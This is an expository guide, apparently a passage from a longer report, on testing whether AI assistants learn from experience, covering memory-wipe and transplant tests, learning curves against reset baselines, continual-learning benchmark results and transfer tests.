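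Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates how large a difference between two models must be to count as significant on a benchmark of 164 programming questions. A typical comparison needs a difference of about 11 points if it is unpaired, 8 if it is paired, and 2 to 4 if it is paired and averages over repeated answers.

These calculations treat the tasks as independent, but in a stateful run they aren't. One bad note saved after the third invoice can cause errors on the next fifty. Jia and Li's original comparison had this problem. A paired test found a statistically significant gain from one memory system that an unpaired test had missed, but the gain depended entirely on one lucky set of practice drives. Testing more merges with the same memories wouldn't have revealed that.

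The remedy is to run the system from scratch several times, with the tasks in a different order each time. Order has little effect on a system without memory. In *Speculate with Memory* (2026), scores without memory moved by at most 1.6 points across three orders, while one memory setup ranged from 38.0% to 42.4%. Yan and colleagues found a far larger effect when they shuffled 50 telecom support tasks three ways. One memory method averaged 50%, the same as the score without memory, but with a spread of 36 points either side. A tester who tried only one order could easily have reported a large gain or a large loss.

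The tester should then calculate one gain per sequence and base the margin on how much those gains differ. If five sequences gave gains of 12, 3, 15, −2 and 8 points, the average would be about 7. The 95% margin would be about 8.5, using the larger multiplier needed for such a small sample, so even five full sequences wouldn't be enough to rule out zero gain.

An easy way to check the whole procedure is to compare two reset runs with each other. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar null test, comparing two samples from the same model, so the true difference is zero. It also cites a finding that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small, which would make the real margins of error roughly 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide as the published ones. If two reset runs of the invoice assistant differ by eight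 points, the manager should give little weight to a stateful run that beats one of them by ten.

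## Testing whether improvement survives when stored memory is wiped

Once the office manager has measured a gain clearly larger than the difference between two reset runs, she can use the wipe test to find out where it is stored. She clears every memory store and measures how much of the gain remains.

### The procedure

A wipe is usually irreversible, so she should first export the notes and copy the working folder. If the vendor can duplicate the account, she should wipe the duplicate. The test has five steps:

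1. Measure the gain, with a stateful run and a reset run.
2. Stop new writes. The assistant can still read its notes but saves nothing more.
3. Block reads. The notes stay where they are, but the software no longer puts them into the context window.
4. Clear every store in the inventory and open a new conversation.
5. Re-test on fresh variants of the same tasks, with writing still switched off.

A fresh variant is the same kind of invoice with a different client, items and amounts. If she reused the old invoices, the assistant could copy a finished one left in some folder, which would look like skill. The assistant could also begin relearning the firm's codes from the first few test invoices if she let it keep writing to memory. Before she starts, she should also set aside one pool of invoices and divide it at random among the runs. Otherwise a harder batch after the wipe would look like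 lost learning.

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* matches the three interventions to what a tester may want to separate: how a system records experience, how it uses the record, and how much the record contributes overall. If the assistant's score was rising and levels off when the tester stops new writes, new notes were driving the improvement. If it keeps rising, experience is accumulating somewhere the tester hasn't listed. Blocking reads then shows how much the existing notes contribute. Clearing the stores should make little further difference. If the score drops again, some part of the product was still reading the notes by another route.

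Many consumer products have only one memory switch, which may control both reading and writing. In that case, a tester can go straight from measuring the improvement to clearing the stored memory, though she will learn less about any surprising result.

The result is the surviving share of the gain:

surviving share = (wiped score − reset score) / (stateful score − reset score)

If the reset run gets 60% of invoices right, the stateful run 80% and the wiped run 65%, the surviving share is (65 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 5/20, or 25%.

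This ratio is noisier than either score. With 400 invoices per run, the 5-point difference between the wiped and reset runs has a margin of error of about ±7 points, so the true share could be anywhere from zero to about 60%. The ratio is also meaningless if there was no gain.

### Why a frozen model with notes must fail

Xu and colleagues write the probability of an output as P(X | θ, C). For a frozen model, the parameters θ stay at θ₀, so only the context C can differ between runs:

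- stateful run: P(X | θ₀, task and notes)
- reset run: P(X | θ₀, task)
- wiped run: P(X | θ₀, task)

The reset and wiped runs are the same, so their scores can differ only by chance, and the expected share of the improvement that survives the wipe is zero. This holds even if the notes contain general rules because, as Xu and colleagues argue, the model's competence without the notes has not changed since the first day.

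The argument is a deduction, so it doesn't need an experiment, but it assumes that the parameters are frozen and the wipe is complete. If the surviving share is clearly above zero, either trained parameters have changed or the wipe missed something.

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) partially wiped an agent's memory. They left thirteen copies of the agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, on a simulated island with twelve blocks, a rock and a ring for 30 hours each, without a task. Every hour the software cleared the context window and reset the island, but kept the agent's workspace, including its notes and any programs it had written.

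Afterwards, each agent had an hour to pursue each of four goals, and Cloos and colleagues compared it with agents whose notes were blank. The experienced agents got an average of 10.3 objects onto the island's highest point, while the agents with blank notes averaged 3.5.

Almost all of the experienced agents had discovered that throwing the rock hard enough creates extra blocks. This matters for building five-block towers, because twelve blocks are enough for only two. One agent built six towers on average. When Cloos and colleagues deleted every mention of the trick from its notes, it built two, and its scores on the other three goals stayed the same. The unchanged scores make it unlikely that the deletion had simply confused the agent.

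Deleting notes can also improve performance. Another agent had falsely noted that it couldn't stack blocks reliably by placing them and had to throw them. It built taller towers once that claim was deleted. After a third agent lost its note on throwing in mid-jump, it took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to throw a block onto the high point, but it got more objects up there, apparently because it went back to placing them by hand. The share of improvement that survives a wipe can therefore exceed 100% when some of the notes were harmful.

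On a fourth goal, building the tallest single tower, experienced and inexperienced agents did about equally well. Cloos and colleagues suggest that inexperienced agents may be able to learn the necessary skill during the hour-long test. Short test tasks reduce this problem.

### Moving the store to a fresh copy

If the gain disappears with the store, the store was necessary for it. To find out whether the store is also sufficient, the manager can copy it into a fresh copy of the same model and test that. The share of the gain that moves is:

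moved share = (transplant score − reset score) / (stateful score − reset score)

| Surviving share | Moved share | Where the improvement probably is |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | Near 100% | In the store |
| Near 100% | Near 0 | In trained parameters, or somewhere the inventory missed |
| Near 100% | Near 100% | In both places |
| Near 0 | Near 0 | In a combination, such as a model trained to read its own notes |

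In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) swapped memory stores between two different models. Their company sells the memory system they tested. The agents handled requests from 97 simulated bank customers, four times each. After a failure, the agent received the correct sequence of actions and wrote a rule based on it. The researchers froze the finished stores before swapping them.

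Mistral Large succeeded in 6.4% of attempts without memory and 28.9% with the memory store that Claude Sonnet 5 had built. With its own store, Mistral had reached about 24% by its fourth attempt at each task, so it did at least as well with Sonnet's notes as with its own. Mistral's gains from those notes can't have been in Sonnet's weights, because Mistral used the notes without the weights. Sonnet went from 24.8% to 31.4% with Mistral's store, which held less that Sonnet could use because Mistral had solved only seven of the tasks that Sonnet never solved alone.

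Each condition was run only once, on the same tasks that had produced the rules. The experiment is good evidence that the improvement came from the store, but not that the rules would help with new kinds of request, which Tablan and colleagues say they didn't measure.

They also cite earlier work in which giving one model's memory to another made the second model perform worse than it did with no memory, because the notes contained the first model's habits as well as facts about the task. The manager should therefore use the same model version for her transplant. Otherwise, a failure may mean only that the notes don't suit the new model.

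### False passes and false fails

A false pass occurs when the improvement survives the wipe because it was stored somewhere other than the model or the cleared memory. The most common cause is probably an incomplete wipe, since summaries can remain after the records they came from are deleted. A product may also prepare a user's profile in the background and keep using the cached copy until the next refresh. Waiting a day before re-testing helps with cached profiles.

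The manager can check a wipe by planting a fact nobody could guess. She tells the assistant that the firm's code for window cleaning is 7731, confirms in a new conversation that it remembers, clears the memory stores and asks again. If it still answers 7731, she has probably missed a store. If it doesn't, the wipe may still be incomplete, because an older correction may remain in a summary written before she planted the code.

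Improvements can also persist in the files the assistant worked on. If it corrected the firm's invoice template in March, the template will still produce the right date format after every note is gone. The island agents wrote programs as well as notes, so a saved program for throwing the rock could have preserved the trick after its description disappeared from the notes. To rule this out, the tester should restore the working folder from a copy made on the first day. The manager probably also writes clearer requests after six months, so she should use the same wording in every run.

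A false fail misses learning that took place in trained parameters. Suppose the vendor has trained an adapter on this firm's work that taught the model to look up the accounting code in the notes before filling in an invoice. With the notes gone, the model may search an empty store and leave the field blank, where an untrained model would have made a reasonable guess. The score after the wipe doesn't measure the adapted model's skill at using notes.

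She can detect this by giving the wiped assistant and a fresh one the same new notes about an invented firm. If the wiped assistant makes better use of them, some skill has survived. The same check can reveal a retrieval component that has been trained on experience.

The wipe can also remove too much. A button that deletes all of a customer's data may delete the firm's adapter along with the notes, so the tester needs to ask the vendor what the button deletes.

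A different problem arises if the vendor trains one model on corrections from all its customers, because a fresh account then gets the improved model too. The reset score rises along with the stateful score, so the gain, which is the difference between them, excludes the improvement even before the wipe. Only a comparison with an older version of the model would show the improvement.

### Systems that pass with the source text withheld

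A system can pass the wipe test if training has stored the effect of a text in its weights. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, called SEAL. It reads a short encyclopedia-style passage and writes a list of implications, such as inferences and restatements. The software then trains an adapter on the passage and the list, and the adapted model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.

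SEAL also learns to write better training material. The model writes five lists for each passage, and the software trains a separate copy of the model on each list and tests it. The software then trains the model to write more lists like the one that led to the best answers. Zweiger and colleagues did this twice, with 50 passages each time, using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

| Training before the test | Correct after one passage | Correct after 200 passages together |
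|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and the untrained model's implications | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

The untrained model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly without the passage, which is the reset score. After SEAL training, it scored 47.0% without the passage, 14.3 points higher. If the untrained model could answer 90% with the passage, the passage would add 57.3 points, and the surviving share would be 14.3/57.3, or 25%.

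Training on the passage alone changed the model's weights but raised its score by less than a point, and with 200 passages it did slightly worse than before training. The fact that a vendor trains on customers' data is therefore not enough to show that its model learns anything useful from the data.

Zweiger and colleagues also found that SEAL's performance on earlier passages declined as it updated itself on new ones. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) used the same test but left the original passage out of the training data, including when it reproduced SEAL's baselines.

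Asawa, Dimakis and Zaharia (2026), in *SIEVE*, trained rules into a model so that it could apply them without seeing them. Their method starts from the rules and just three example questions. A language model splits the text into separate rules, invents thousands of practice questions, and checks which rules each question needs. The original model then answers with only those rules in view, and training adjusts its weights until it gives similar answers without them. In Xu and colleagues' notation, training looks for new parameters θ′ such that:

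P(X | θ′, question) ≈ P(X | θ₀, question and rules)

In one test, the model had to price a shopping cart under 30 discount rules. With the rules withheld, the trained model priced 36% of carts correctly. An otherwise similar method that showed the model all 30 rules during training reached 30%, and training on the three example questions alone reached 3%.

In its best result on this test, SIEVE's accuracy was also 37.7% higher, in relative terms, than that of the untrained model with every rule in its context window. If that model counts as the stateful run, the surviving share is above 100%. This is probably because SIEVE's model had learned in training which rules apply to which carts, while the untrained model had to sort through all 30 each time. The trained model still got most prices wrong, so a shop couldn't use it.

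SIEVE also trained a model on a grammar book for Kalamang, a language with very few written resources. Without the book, the trained model scored 24.48 on a 100-point scale of overlap with correct translations, compared with 15.88 for a model with no knowledge of the language. Asawa and colleagues report in one place that the trained model matched an untrained model that could read the book, and in another that it fell short.

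The method failed with Llama 3.1 8B, which priced only 4.5% of carts correctly with the rules in view and so had few correct answers of its own to learn from. After training, it priced 3.4% correctly. Asawa and colleagues also got worse results when they trained an adapter instead of the whole model, which is a drawback for anyone who wants an update that an operator can easily remove.

Both projects used small models and texts that researchers had chosen. They show that current methods can produce improvements that survive a memory wipe, but neither system learned from its own work with users.

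### The patient who improved without remembering

Henry Molaison, the patient known as H.M., is a human precedent. He had surgery on both temporal lobes to relieve his epilepsy. *Memory, modelling and Marr* reports that he could then hold information for a few minutes but could not form new long-term memories.

The psychologist Brenda Milner had the amnesic patient H.M. trace a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. According to *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*, he improved over three days, although each day he neither remembered the task nor found it familiar. The improvement therefore must not have depended on recalling the practice. If his first day counts as the baseline, some of the gain survived without that memory.

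*Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* warns against separating skill from knowledge too sharply, because H.M. received verbal instructions every time and used them. The skill he retained shows what practice had added to those instructions. For the same reason, the manager has to give the wiped and reset runs identical instructions. Her assistant is probably the opposite of H.M., with excellent records of its practice but no more skill than it had on the first day.

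### If the notebook is part of the learner

*The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) gives the philosophical case against treating a failed wipe test as a failure to learn. It imagines Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes useful information in a notebook and consults it as others consult their memories. It argues that this information "functions just like the information constituting an ordinary non-occurrent belief" (quoted in Philosophy Now's *The Notebook*), meaning a belief someone holds but isn't currently thinking about. The philosopher Brie Gertler calls this the more contentious half of the argument, the other half being that a calculator someone always carries and consistently uses may be part of her thinking.

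If "The Extended Mind" is right that Otto's notebook is part of his mind, taking it away is a kind of brain damage. He will fail questions he could have answered the day before, but that doesn't show he never learned the answers. Likewise, wiping an AI assistant's stored memory would damage the learner, so failing a test afterward wouldn't show that it hadn't learned.

This is a good objection to concluding that the system learned nothing because the gain vanished, but it does not undermine the measurement. Neurologists also learn what a part of the brain does by studying people who have lost it, as Milner did with H.M. Someone who counts the notebook as part of Otto can still want to know whether an address is in the notebook or in his head, because only the notebook can be stolen.

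The comparison also fits some products better than others. Otto consults his notebook routinely, and an assistant that loads its notes at the start of every conversation comes close to that. The comparison fits less well if the assistant searches its notes only when a request looks relevant, because it may often miss notes it needs, such as the London note when the manager types "Camden".

### If reading examples already changes the weights

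Another objection, drawn from the mathematics of in-context learning, is that a frozen model trains itself when it reads its notes. Gradient descent, the usual way of training a network, adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. *Learning without training* (2025) shows that, in a simplified model, reading a set of examples has exactly the same effect on the output as one step of gradient descent. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the underlying result to more realistic versions of the transformer, the kind of network behind current language models.

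With a single weight ω that multiplies an input x to predict an output y, the step is:

ω = ω₀ − η × Σ (ω₀xᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ

Here ω₀ is the stored weight, η is the step size, and the sum runs over the examples in the context. Suppose the true rule is to double the input, the stored weight is 0 and η is 0.1. With two examples, 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, the sum is −2 − 8 = −10, and the model behaves as if its weight were 1. With only the first example, it behaves as if its weight were 0.2. With no examples, the sum is empty and the model behaves as if its weight were 0, the stored value.

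The last case is the wipe test, and it supports Xu and colleagues' reply that the implicit update is temporary. The stored weight was 0 throughout, so the model has to redo the step every time it reads the examples and can't do so without them. Innocenti and Achour themselves define in-context learning as happening "without any parameter updates".

A model that loses all its improvement when its memory is wiped may still have been doing more than looking up answers. A model that works out a rule afresh from its notes in every conversation would score zero, the same as one that copies an old invoice. A high score would not settle the matter either, since training could have made the model memorise the old invoices in a form that also helps with close variants.

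The wipe test therefore shows where an improvement is stored, but not whether the system has learned. A gain that disappears when the notes are wiped can still count as learning in the broad sense, but not in the strict sense. The location matters to the manager under either definition. If the firm's accounting codes are in the memory store, she can correct a wrong one right away and may be able to move the rest to another vendor, whereas she depends on the current vendor for both if the codes are in an adapter.

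## Measuring learning curves across repeated tasks

The wipe test shows where a gain is stored, but not how it built up. A learning curve shows this by plotting a system's scores against the number of related tasks it has already done. If the office manager's assistant has learned from the firm's invoices, it should do better on the hundredth invoice than a reset copy would.

### Running the sequence

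The manager needs a series of invoices that share something the assistant could learn, such as the firm's private accounting codes. She then takes four steps:

1. Run the assistant through the series in order, letting it keep its notes and correcting it in the same way after each invoice.
2. Give the same invoices to a reset copy, which starts each one with empty stores.
3. Repeat both runs with the invoices in several different orders.
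4. Average the scores at each position in the series, and plot the stateful and reset scores as two lines on one chart.

At any point, the gap between the lines is the gain. The horizontal axis should count completed invoices rather than days, because an assistant gains no experience while idle. Shuffling the invoices spreads the hard ones roughly evenly along the axis.

The two lines should start at the same point, because the stateful run has no experience to use on the first invoice. If it is already ahead on that invoice by more than chance would explain, the runs differ in some other way, perhaps because of a note left over from an earlier test.

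Estimating a curve's shape takes more data than estimating its average. With five orders and blocks of 20 invoices, each point averages 100 results, so the gap between the lines again has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Small bumps in the curves are therefore not evidence of a real change in performance.

### Why a rising score can mislead

Suppose the firm bills its complicated contracts early in the year, so the later invoices are easier, and the manager runs them all in date order:

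| Invoices | Stateful score | Reset score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| 41–60 | 56% | 53% | 3 |
| 81–100 | 70% | 65% | 5 |

The assistant's score rose by 30 points, but the reset copy's score rose by 25 without any experience, so experience accounts for only 5 points of the assistant's gain. A vendor who showed only the stateful column could truthfully claim a 30-point rise.

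Rising difficulty can also hide learning. If the later invoices were harder, the stateful score might stay at 60% while the reset score fell from 60% to 45%. The manager would see no improvement, although experience was now adding 15 points.

Asawa (2026) points out in *Beyond Static Intelligence* that a high total is no better as evidence. For example, in the poker task from Asawa and colleagues' Continual Learning Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 won 340 big blinds (the larger of the game's two forced bets) over 120 hands when it could see its earlier hands, and 317 when it couldn't. Gemini 3.1 Pro won only 76 with its history, 33 more than without it. Sonnet played much better, but Gemini's gain was clearer because Sonnet's 23 extra big blinds could have been due to chance.

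The same caution applies to any score that follows practice. Epoch AI runs a card-game benchmark in which a model gets eight learning playthroughs and then two scored ones, and it publishes the better of the two scores. That score measures how well a model plays after practice, but measuring how much the practice helped also requires runs without it. Epoch AI has made such comparisons, but since September 2026 it has analysed them internally instead of publishing the charts.

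### What the shape suggests

An early jump usually means the system discovered something useful for nearly every later task. In the product-review database, for example, an agent that works out that "g2" means electronics can use that fact on the next question about electronics.

A slow rise in scores suggests that experience has to accumulate piece by piece, but it doesn't show that a skill is developing. Suppose the firm has 50 equally common clients, and the assistant only fills in a lookup table, saving one rule for each client it meets. It will have met about 40% of the clients after 25 invoices, 64% after 50, and 87% after 100. Its scores will climb quickly and then level off, just as they do in a textbook learning curve.

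When a learning curve flattens, the tester should check how much room for improvement remains. A system that scores 95% may have little left to learn, but if it levels off at 60%, the feedback may no longer contain anything new, or the memory store may hold useful notes that the search doesn't find.

When the gap between the stateful and reset scores shrinks because the stateful score fell, that points to outdated notes, bad generalisations or a crowded store. If the stateful score held steady and the reset score rose, the vendor has probably released a better model that depends less on the notes, and the assistant's performance hasn't declined.

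Sudden steps in a learning curve are harder to interpret. An assistant that improves overnight may have trained an adapter or rewritten its notes.

### Why exact repeats measure only recall

If the manager used the same 20 invoices five times, the assistant could copy its finished invoices, as in the wipe test, even though the difficulty would stay constant. Tablan and colleagues' bank agents repeated each request four times, so a rising score across the rounds mainly shows that the agents could use an answer they had already seen.

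*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* treats replaying the same or a nearly identical episode as the least demanding test of reuse. A learning curve should use unseen variants of the same kind of task, which are harder. Tasks of a different kind are harder still and belong in the transfer test.

A few exact repeats are still useful as a check. If the assistant improves on the repeated invoices but not on the new ones, it is recalling answers.

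### Continual Learning Bench

Asawa and colleagues released Continual Learning Bench in June 2026. It applies the paired design to 301 tasks in six domains, and in each domain something changes along the way:

| Domain | Tasks | What a system could learn | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio monitoring | 90 scans | Which channels exist, including silent ones | New channels appear in two later stages |
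| Software repair | 19 bugs | Where the relevant code and tests are | The last ten bugs are in a different project |
| Patient survival | 20 datasets | What predicts survival from an invented disease | A new study, coded differently, begins every four datasets |
| Database queries | 40 questions | Table names, units and quirks | A migration follows question 20 |
| Poker | 120 hands | The fixed habits of three scripted opponents | The opponent changes four times |
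| Sales forecasting | 12 yearly forecasts | Growth rates of furniture types in three cities | Each stage adds different irrelevant data |

The database migration is a good test because some old knowledge stops working without causing an error. The electronics table gets a new column of updated prices, but the old price column stays in place, so an agent that follows its notes will still get a price, which may be wrong. Elsewhere, a new column for verified purchases covers only 70% of the rows, and the migration splits some dates into separate year and month columns. Much of the database stays the same, so an agent that discarded all its notes would lose some that are still correct.

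Asawa and colleagues compared six ways of carrying experience from one task to the next. The simplest, full context, keeps the whole history in the context window. A notepad system has the model rewrite a page of notes as it works. Mem0 extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant. ACE (agentic context engineering) updates a "playbook" of lessons after each task. The other two are the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, which each keep one long conversation and compress it as it grows.

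Each system except Codex went through every sequence five times, with the tasks shuffled within each stage where the design allowed. Codex usually had only one run because of its cost.

The six domains use different scores, so Asawa and colleagues divide the gain by the room for improvement, as described earlier. They call the result normalized gain:

normalized gain = (stateful − reset) / (maximum − reset)

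On the database questions, Claude Code averaged 0.551 with its history and 0.205 without it, and the maximum was 1. Its normalized gain was therefore 0.346 / 0.795, or about 44%. Averaging over all six domains gives these results, with 95% margins:

| System | Model | Normalized gain | Cost of one full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30.4 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% ± 5.7 | $38.6 |
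| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18.3 |
| Full context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18.4 |
| Full context | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% ± 4.1 | $49.6 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $31.5 |
| Full context | Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4% ± 3.8 | $7.6 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | $27.2 |
| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4% ± 3.0 | $13.3 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $62.8 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14.3 |
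| Full context | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% ± 3.8 | $15.2 |

### Which differences the results support

Asawa and colleagues conclude that simply keeping the history outperforms dedicated memory systems, and the margins of error support this for some systems. The margin of error for the difference between two systems is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. Sonnet with full context beat ACE by 16.8 points, with a margin of error of about 4.4, and beat Sonnet with a notepad by 7.2 points, with a margin of error of about 5.0. Chance would not readily explain either difference.

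The results don't show that full context beats Mem0. Sonnet led Mem0 by 5.2 points, within the margin of error of about 6.9, and the two systems used different models. When both used GPT-5.4, the difference was 0.1 points with a margin of error of about 11, so the test couldn't have detected even a fairly large advantage for either one. The data do support the conclusion that Mem0 did better than ACE on the same model, at less than a third of the cost.

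ACE's weakness is clearest in radio monitoring, where a system mostly has to remember which channels it has already detected. Over 90 scans, keeping the full history added 26.4 points to GPT-5.4's total score, while ACE's playbook added 0.02.

The published margins of error are too narrow because they leave out variation between runs of the reset baselines. Asawa and colleagues ran each reset baseline only once, reasoning that the order of the tasks can't affect a system without memory. But scores also vary between identical runs, as Bjarnason and colleagues found with coding agents.

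The patient-survival task shows how much this can matter. The five systems that used GPT-5.4 had reset scores from 0.38 to 1.38 out of a possible 3.24. Differences in the surrounding software may explain part of that range. The notepad system had the highest baseline but scored much worse with its notes, for a normalized gain of −48%. Without that loss, its average gain over the six domains would have been about 16% instead of 7.8%. Asawa and colleagues' public leaderboard now lists it at 15.6%.

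Other figures on the leaderboard differ from the paper's by less than 3 points, and Claude Code and Sonnet with full context now tie at 24.1%. The leaderboard still lists only the original twelve systems, although other leaderboards on the same site include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The results therefore describe models from the first half of 2026.

None of the twelve systems updates its weights. The benchmark accepts systems that do, and Asawa says his group plans to test some. The current results can't show whether those systems would learn faster than ones that keep notes. He also cautions that the sequences are medium-length, which may have favoured full context. A history that fits comfortably in the context window after 40 questions might not fit after 4,000.

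### What the individual curves show

Averages can hide very different learning curves. For Sonnet with full context, the stateful score in sales forecasting rises by the third forecast and stays high, while the reset score fluctuates. In radio monitoring, the gain builds steadily as the system assembles its list of channels.

The gain on the database task has a different cause. The reset copy often scores zero on a question because it doesn't answer correctly within its query limit, and the stateful system usually avoids this. Much of the gain comes from avoiding these failures, which a chart of the stateful score alone would not show. On the poker, software repair and patient survival tasks, the two systems' curves are nearly the same.

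Stored experience can also hurt performance. With its notepad, Sonnet won about 200 fewer big blinds at poker than with nothing stored. In sales forecasting, one agent decided from a single score that it had overestimated demand for a king-size bed in New York and forecast flat sales of about 230 a year. After a nearly identical second score, it decided it had underestimated demand and forecast growth to 580. It was reacting to the latest score instead of combining the two.

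### Splitting the gain at each change

A system could achieve the same total gain by carrying its knowledge across a change or by relearning quickly afterward. Asawa and colleagues split normalized gain in two to distinguish these. *Stability* comes from the first task of each stage, when the system has only earlier experience to draw on. *Plasticity* comes from the remaining tasks, when it has also had feedback from the current stage. The two parts add up to the total:

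stability = share of first tasks × (stateful − reset on those tasks) / (maximum − reset on all tasks)

plasticity = share of other tasks × (stateful − reset on those tasks) / (maximum − reset on all tasks)

In the database task, questions 1 and 21 count as first tasks, and they make up 5% of the 40-question sequence. Suppose the reset score averages 0.20 throughout, and the gain averages 0.20 on those two questions and 0.36 on the other 38. Stability is then 0.05 × 0.20 / 0.80, or about 1%, and plasticity is 0.95 × 0.36 / 0.80, or about 43%.

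Stability is small here mainly because only two questions count toward it, and question 1 can't show a gain at all. The low figure therefore doesn't mean the system forgot nearly everything at the migration. The plasticity figure also includes some old knowledge. If an agent learns a table name on question 5 and the migration doesn't change that table, the name still helps on question 30. Comparing one system's stability with another's is therefore safer than comparing it with the same system's plasticity.

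By this measure, the notepad system with Sonnet was the most stable, though it adapted less well to new information. Full context and Claude Code were the most plastic. ACE, and GPT-5.4 with full context, showed almost no stability, so their gains came from experience within each stage. These rankings are tentative because only about 20 of the 301 tasks come first in their stage.

### A gain that turned into a loss

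Longer experience can reverse an early result. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (October 2026) followed Mem0 through 256 training dialogues from IdeaBench, a dataset about generating research ideas. At several checkpoints, it compared Mem0 with a reset version on the same 50 held-out questions. Both used the same frozen model, Qwen3-30B. The memory store could hold up to 8,192 tokens, and the model could read up to 1,024 of them for each question.

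| Training dialogues | Gain in points | Gain after pooling with a repeat |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | +7.10 | +3.18 |
| 128 | −10.43 | −10.38 |
| 256 | −13.93 | −11.60 |

A tester who stopped after 64 dialogues would have concluded that the memory helped. After 256 dialogues, the system scored about 14 points lower than it would have with an empty store.

The capacity limit can't be the cause, because the store levelled off at 3,858 tokens, less than half of what it could hold. For the same reason, a second set of runs with a limit of 32,768 tokens effectively repeated the experiment. Judging from the pooled figures, the repeat showed a loss of about 0.7 points after 64 dialogues, so the early gain is doubtful, but the later losses appeared in both sets of runs.

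In the same paper, consolidating the notes after every 16 or 64 dialogues cut the final store to about 1,800 tokens, but the final gain was still negative. Either poor retrieval or misleading notes could explain the decline. Blocking reads or inspecting the retrieved notes would help tell them apart.

The experiment used one small model, which also did the scoring, and presented the dialogues in three orders. Mem0 kept writing to its store during the test questions, which produced small differences between the two versions even before any training. Testing read-only copies, as Lin and colleagues did, would have avoided this.

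### An exam without a reset run

*Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) is larger and closer to ordinary professional work. More than 50 experts wrote its 120 "ladders", which cover 89 professional roles. Each ladder has five assignments, and an agent must pass each one to unlock the next. On one ladder, the agent compares an old chip design with the latest version, uses its list of fixes to diagnose a faulty counter, and eventually writes a notice to customers about defects in chips already on sale.

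The exam tested 17 combinations of model and agent software, with all model weights frozen. Each combination worked through the ladders in a fixed order and kept its memories and skills from one ladder to the next. In one full run, agents could submit each assignment only once. In another, they could try again after receiving feedback on the general area of a failure.

Claude Code with Opus 5 did best, passing 42.17% of assignments in the one-attempt run and 47.67% in the feedback run. The median improvement across all 17 combinations was 5.33 points. This improvement includes the benefit of a second try, and an agent could correct an assignment after feedback without remembering the lesson for the next one. According to the paper, measuring the value of retained knowledge would require a matched run that resets the agent's stored knowledge before each ladder, but all the published runs kept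 that knowledge.

Without a reset run, the results can look like either decline or learning. In the run with feedback, the median pass rate falls from 62.5% on the first assignment to 8.33% on the fifth. But an agent that fails one assignment automatically fails the rest of the ladder, and the later assignments are harder. The average checklist grows from about 19 items to 37, and the agent has to satisfy every item.

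Among agents that passed the previous assignment, the median pass rate rises from 55% on the second assignment to 80% on the fifth. Selection alone can produce such a rise, even without learning. Suppose an agent that never learns faces 50 easy ladders, where it passes each assignment 90% of the time, and 50 hard ones, where it passes 20% of the time. On average, it will pass 55 first assignments, 45 of them on easy ladders. Because mostly easy ladders remain, it will pass about 77% of the second assignments it reaches and 87% of the third.

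The choice of agent software made a large difference. With the same six models, Hermes-Agent passed an average of 28.17% of assignments in the run with feedback, while OpenClaw passed 16.75%. Hermes-Agent may retain lessons better, or it may just use tools better. A reset run for each would help show which.

### What a curve can establish

When the stateful line rises above a matched reset line and stays there across several orderings of unseen tasks, the system has learned in the broad sense. This result doesn't show where the system stores what it learned. Claude Code achieved its 44% normalized gain on the database questions with frozen weights, and a system that trained an adapter after every question could produce the same line, so even a large gain is no evidence that a model's weights have changed.

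## Testing transfer to related tasks the system has not seen

A learning curve on new invoices shows whether past invoices help the assistant with the next one. A transfer test measures how far that help extends, for example to work that doesn't involve invoices, by giving the assistant tasks at known distances from anything it has done before. Copying a stored answer works only on the closest tasks, so the test can also show whether the assistant has a rule it can apply.

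### Three distances from past work

Suppose the firm's financial year starts in February, so its first quarter runs from February to April. Each accounting code ends in the number of the quarter in which the work took place. The assistant codes some window cleaning from April as WC-2, following the calendar. The manager changes it to WC-1 and explains when the firm's year starts. She can then test that one correction at three distances:

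| Distance | Example | What a right answer takes |
|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicate of a past task | Another April window-cleaning invoice for the same client, with a different amount | Copying WC-1 |
| New variant of the same kind | An invoice to a new client for lift maintenance (LM) in July | Working out that July falls in the firm's second quarter, which gives LM-2 |
| Different task with the same rule | Scheduling the reminders that go out when the third quarter ends | Applying the rule outside invoicing, and choosing 31 October over 30 September |

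An assistant that copied the ending of the April code onto the July invoice would wrongly write LM-1. A note that the firm's year starts in February is enough for all three tasks if the software finds it and the model applies it. The reminders are the hardest case for a memory product because the request mentions neither invoices nor codes, so a search may not return the note.

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* distinguishes stored episodes, facts and procedures. Here the corrected April invoice is an episode, the start of the firm's year is a fact, and a checklist for choosing codes would be a procedure. If the manager can read the store, seeing which of these the assistant saved will help her predict how well it will handle related tasks it has not seen.

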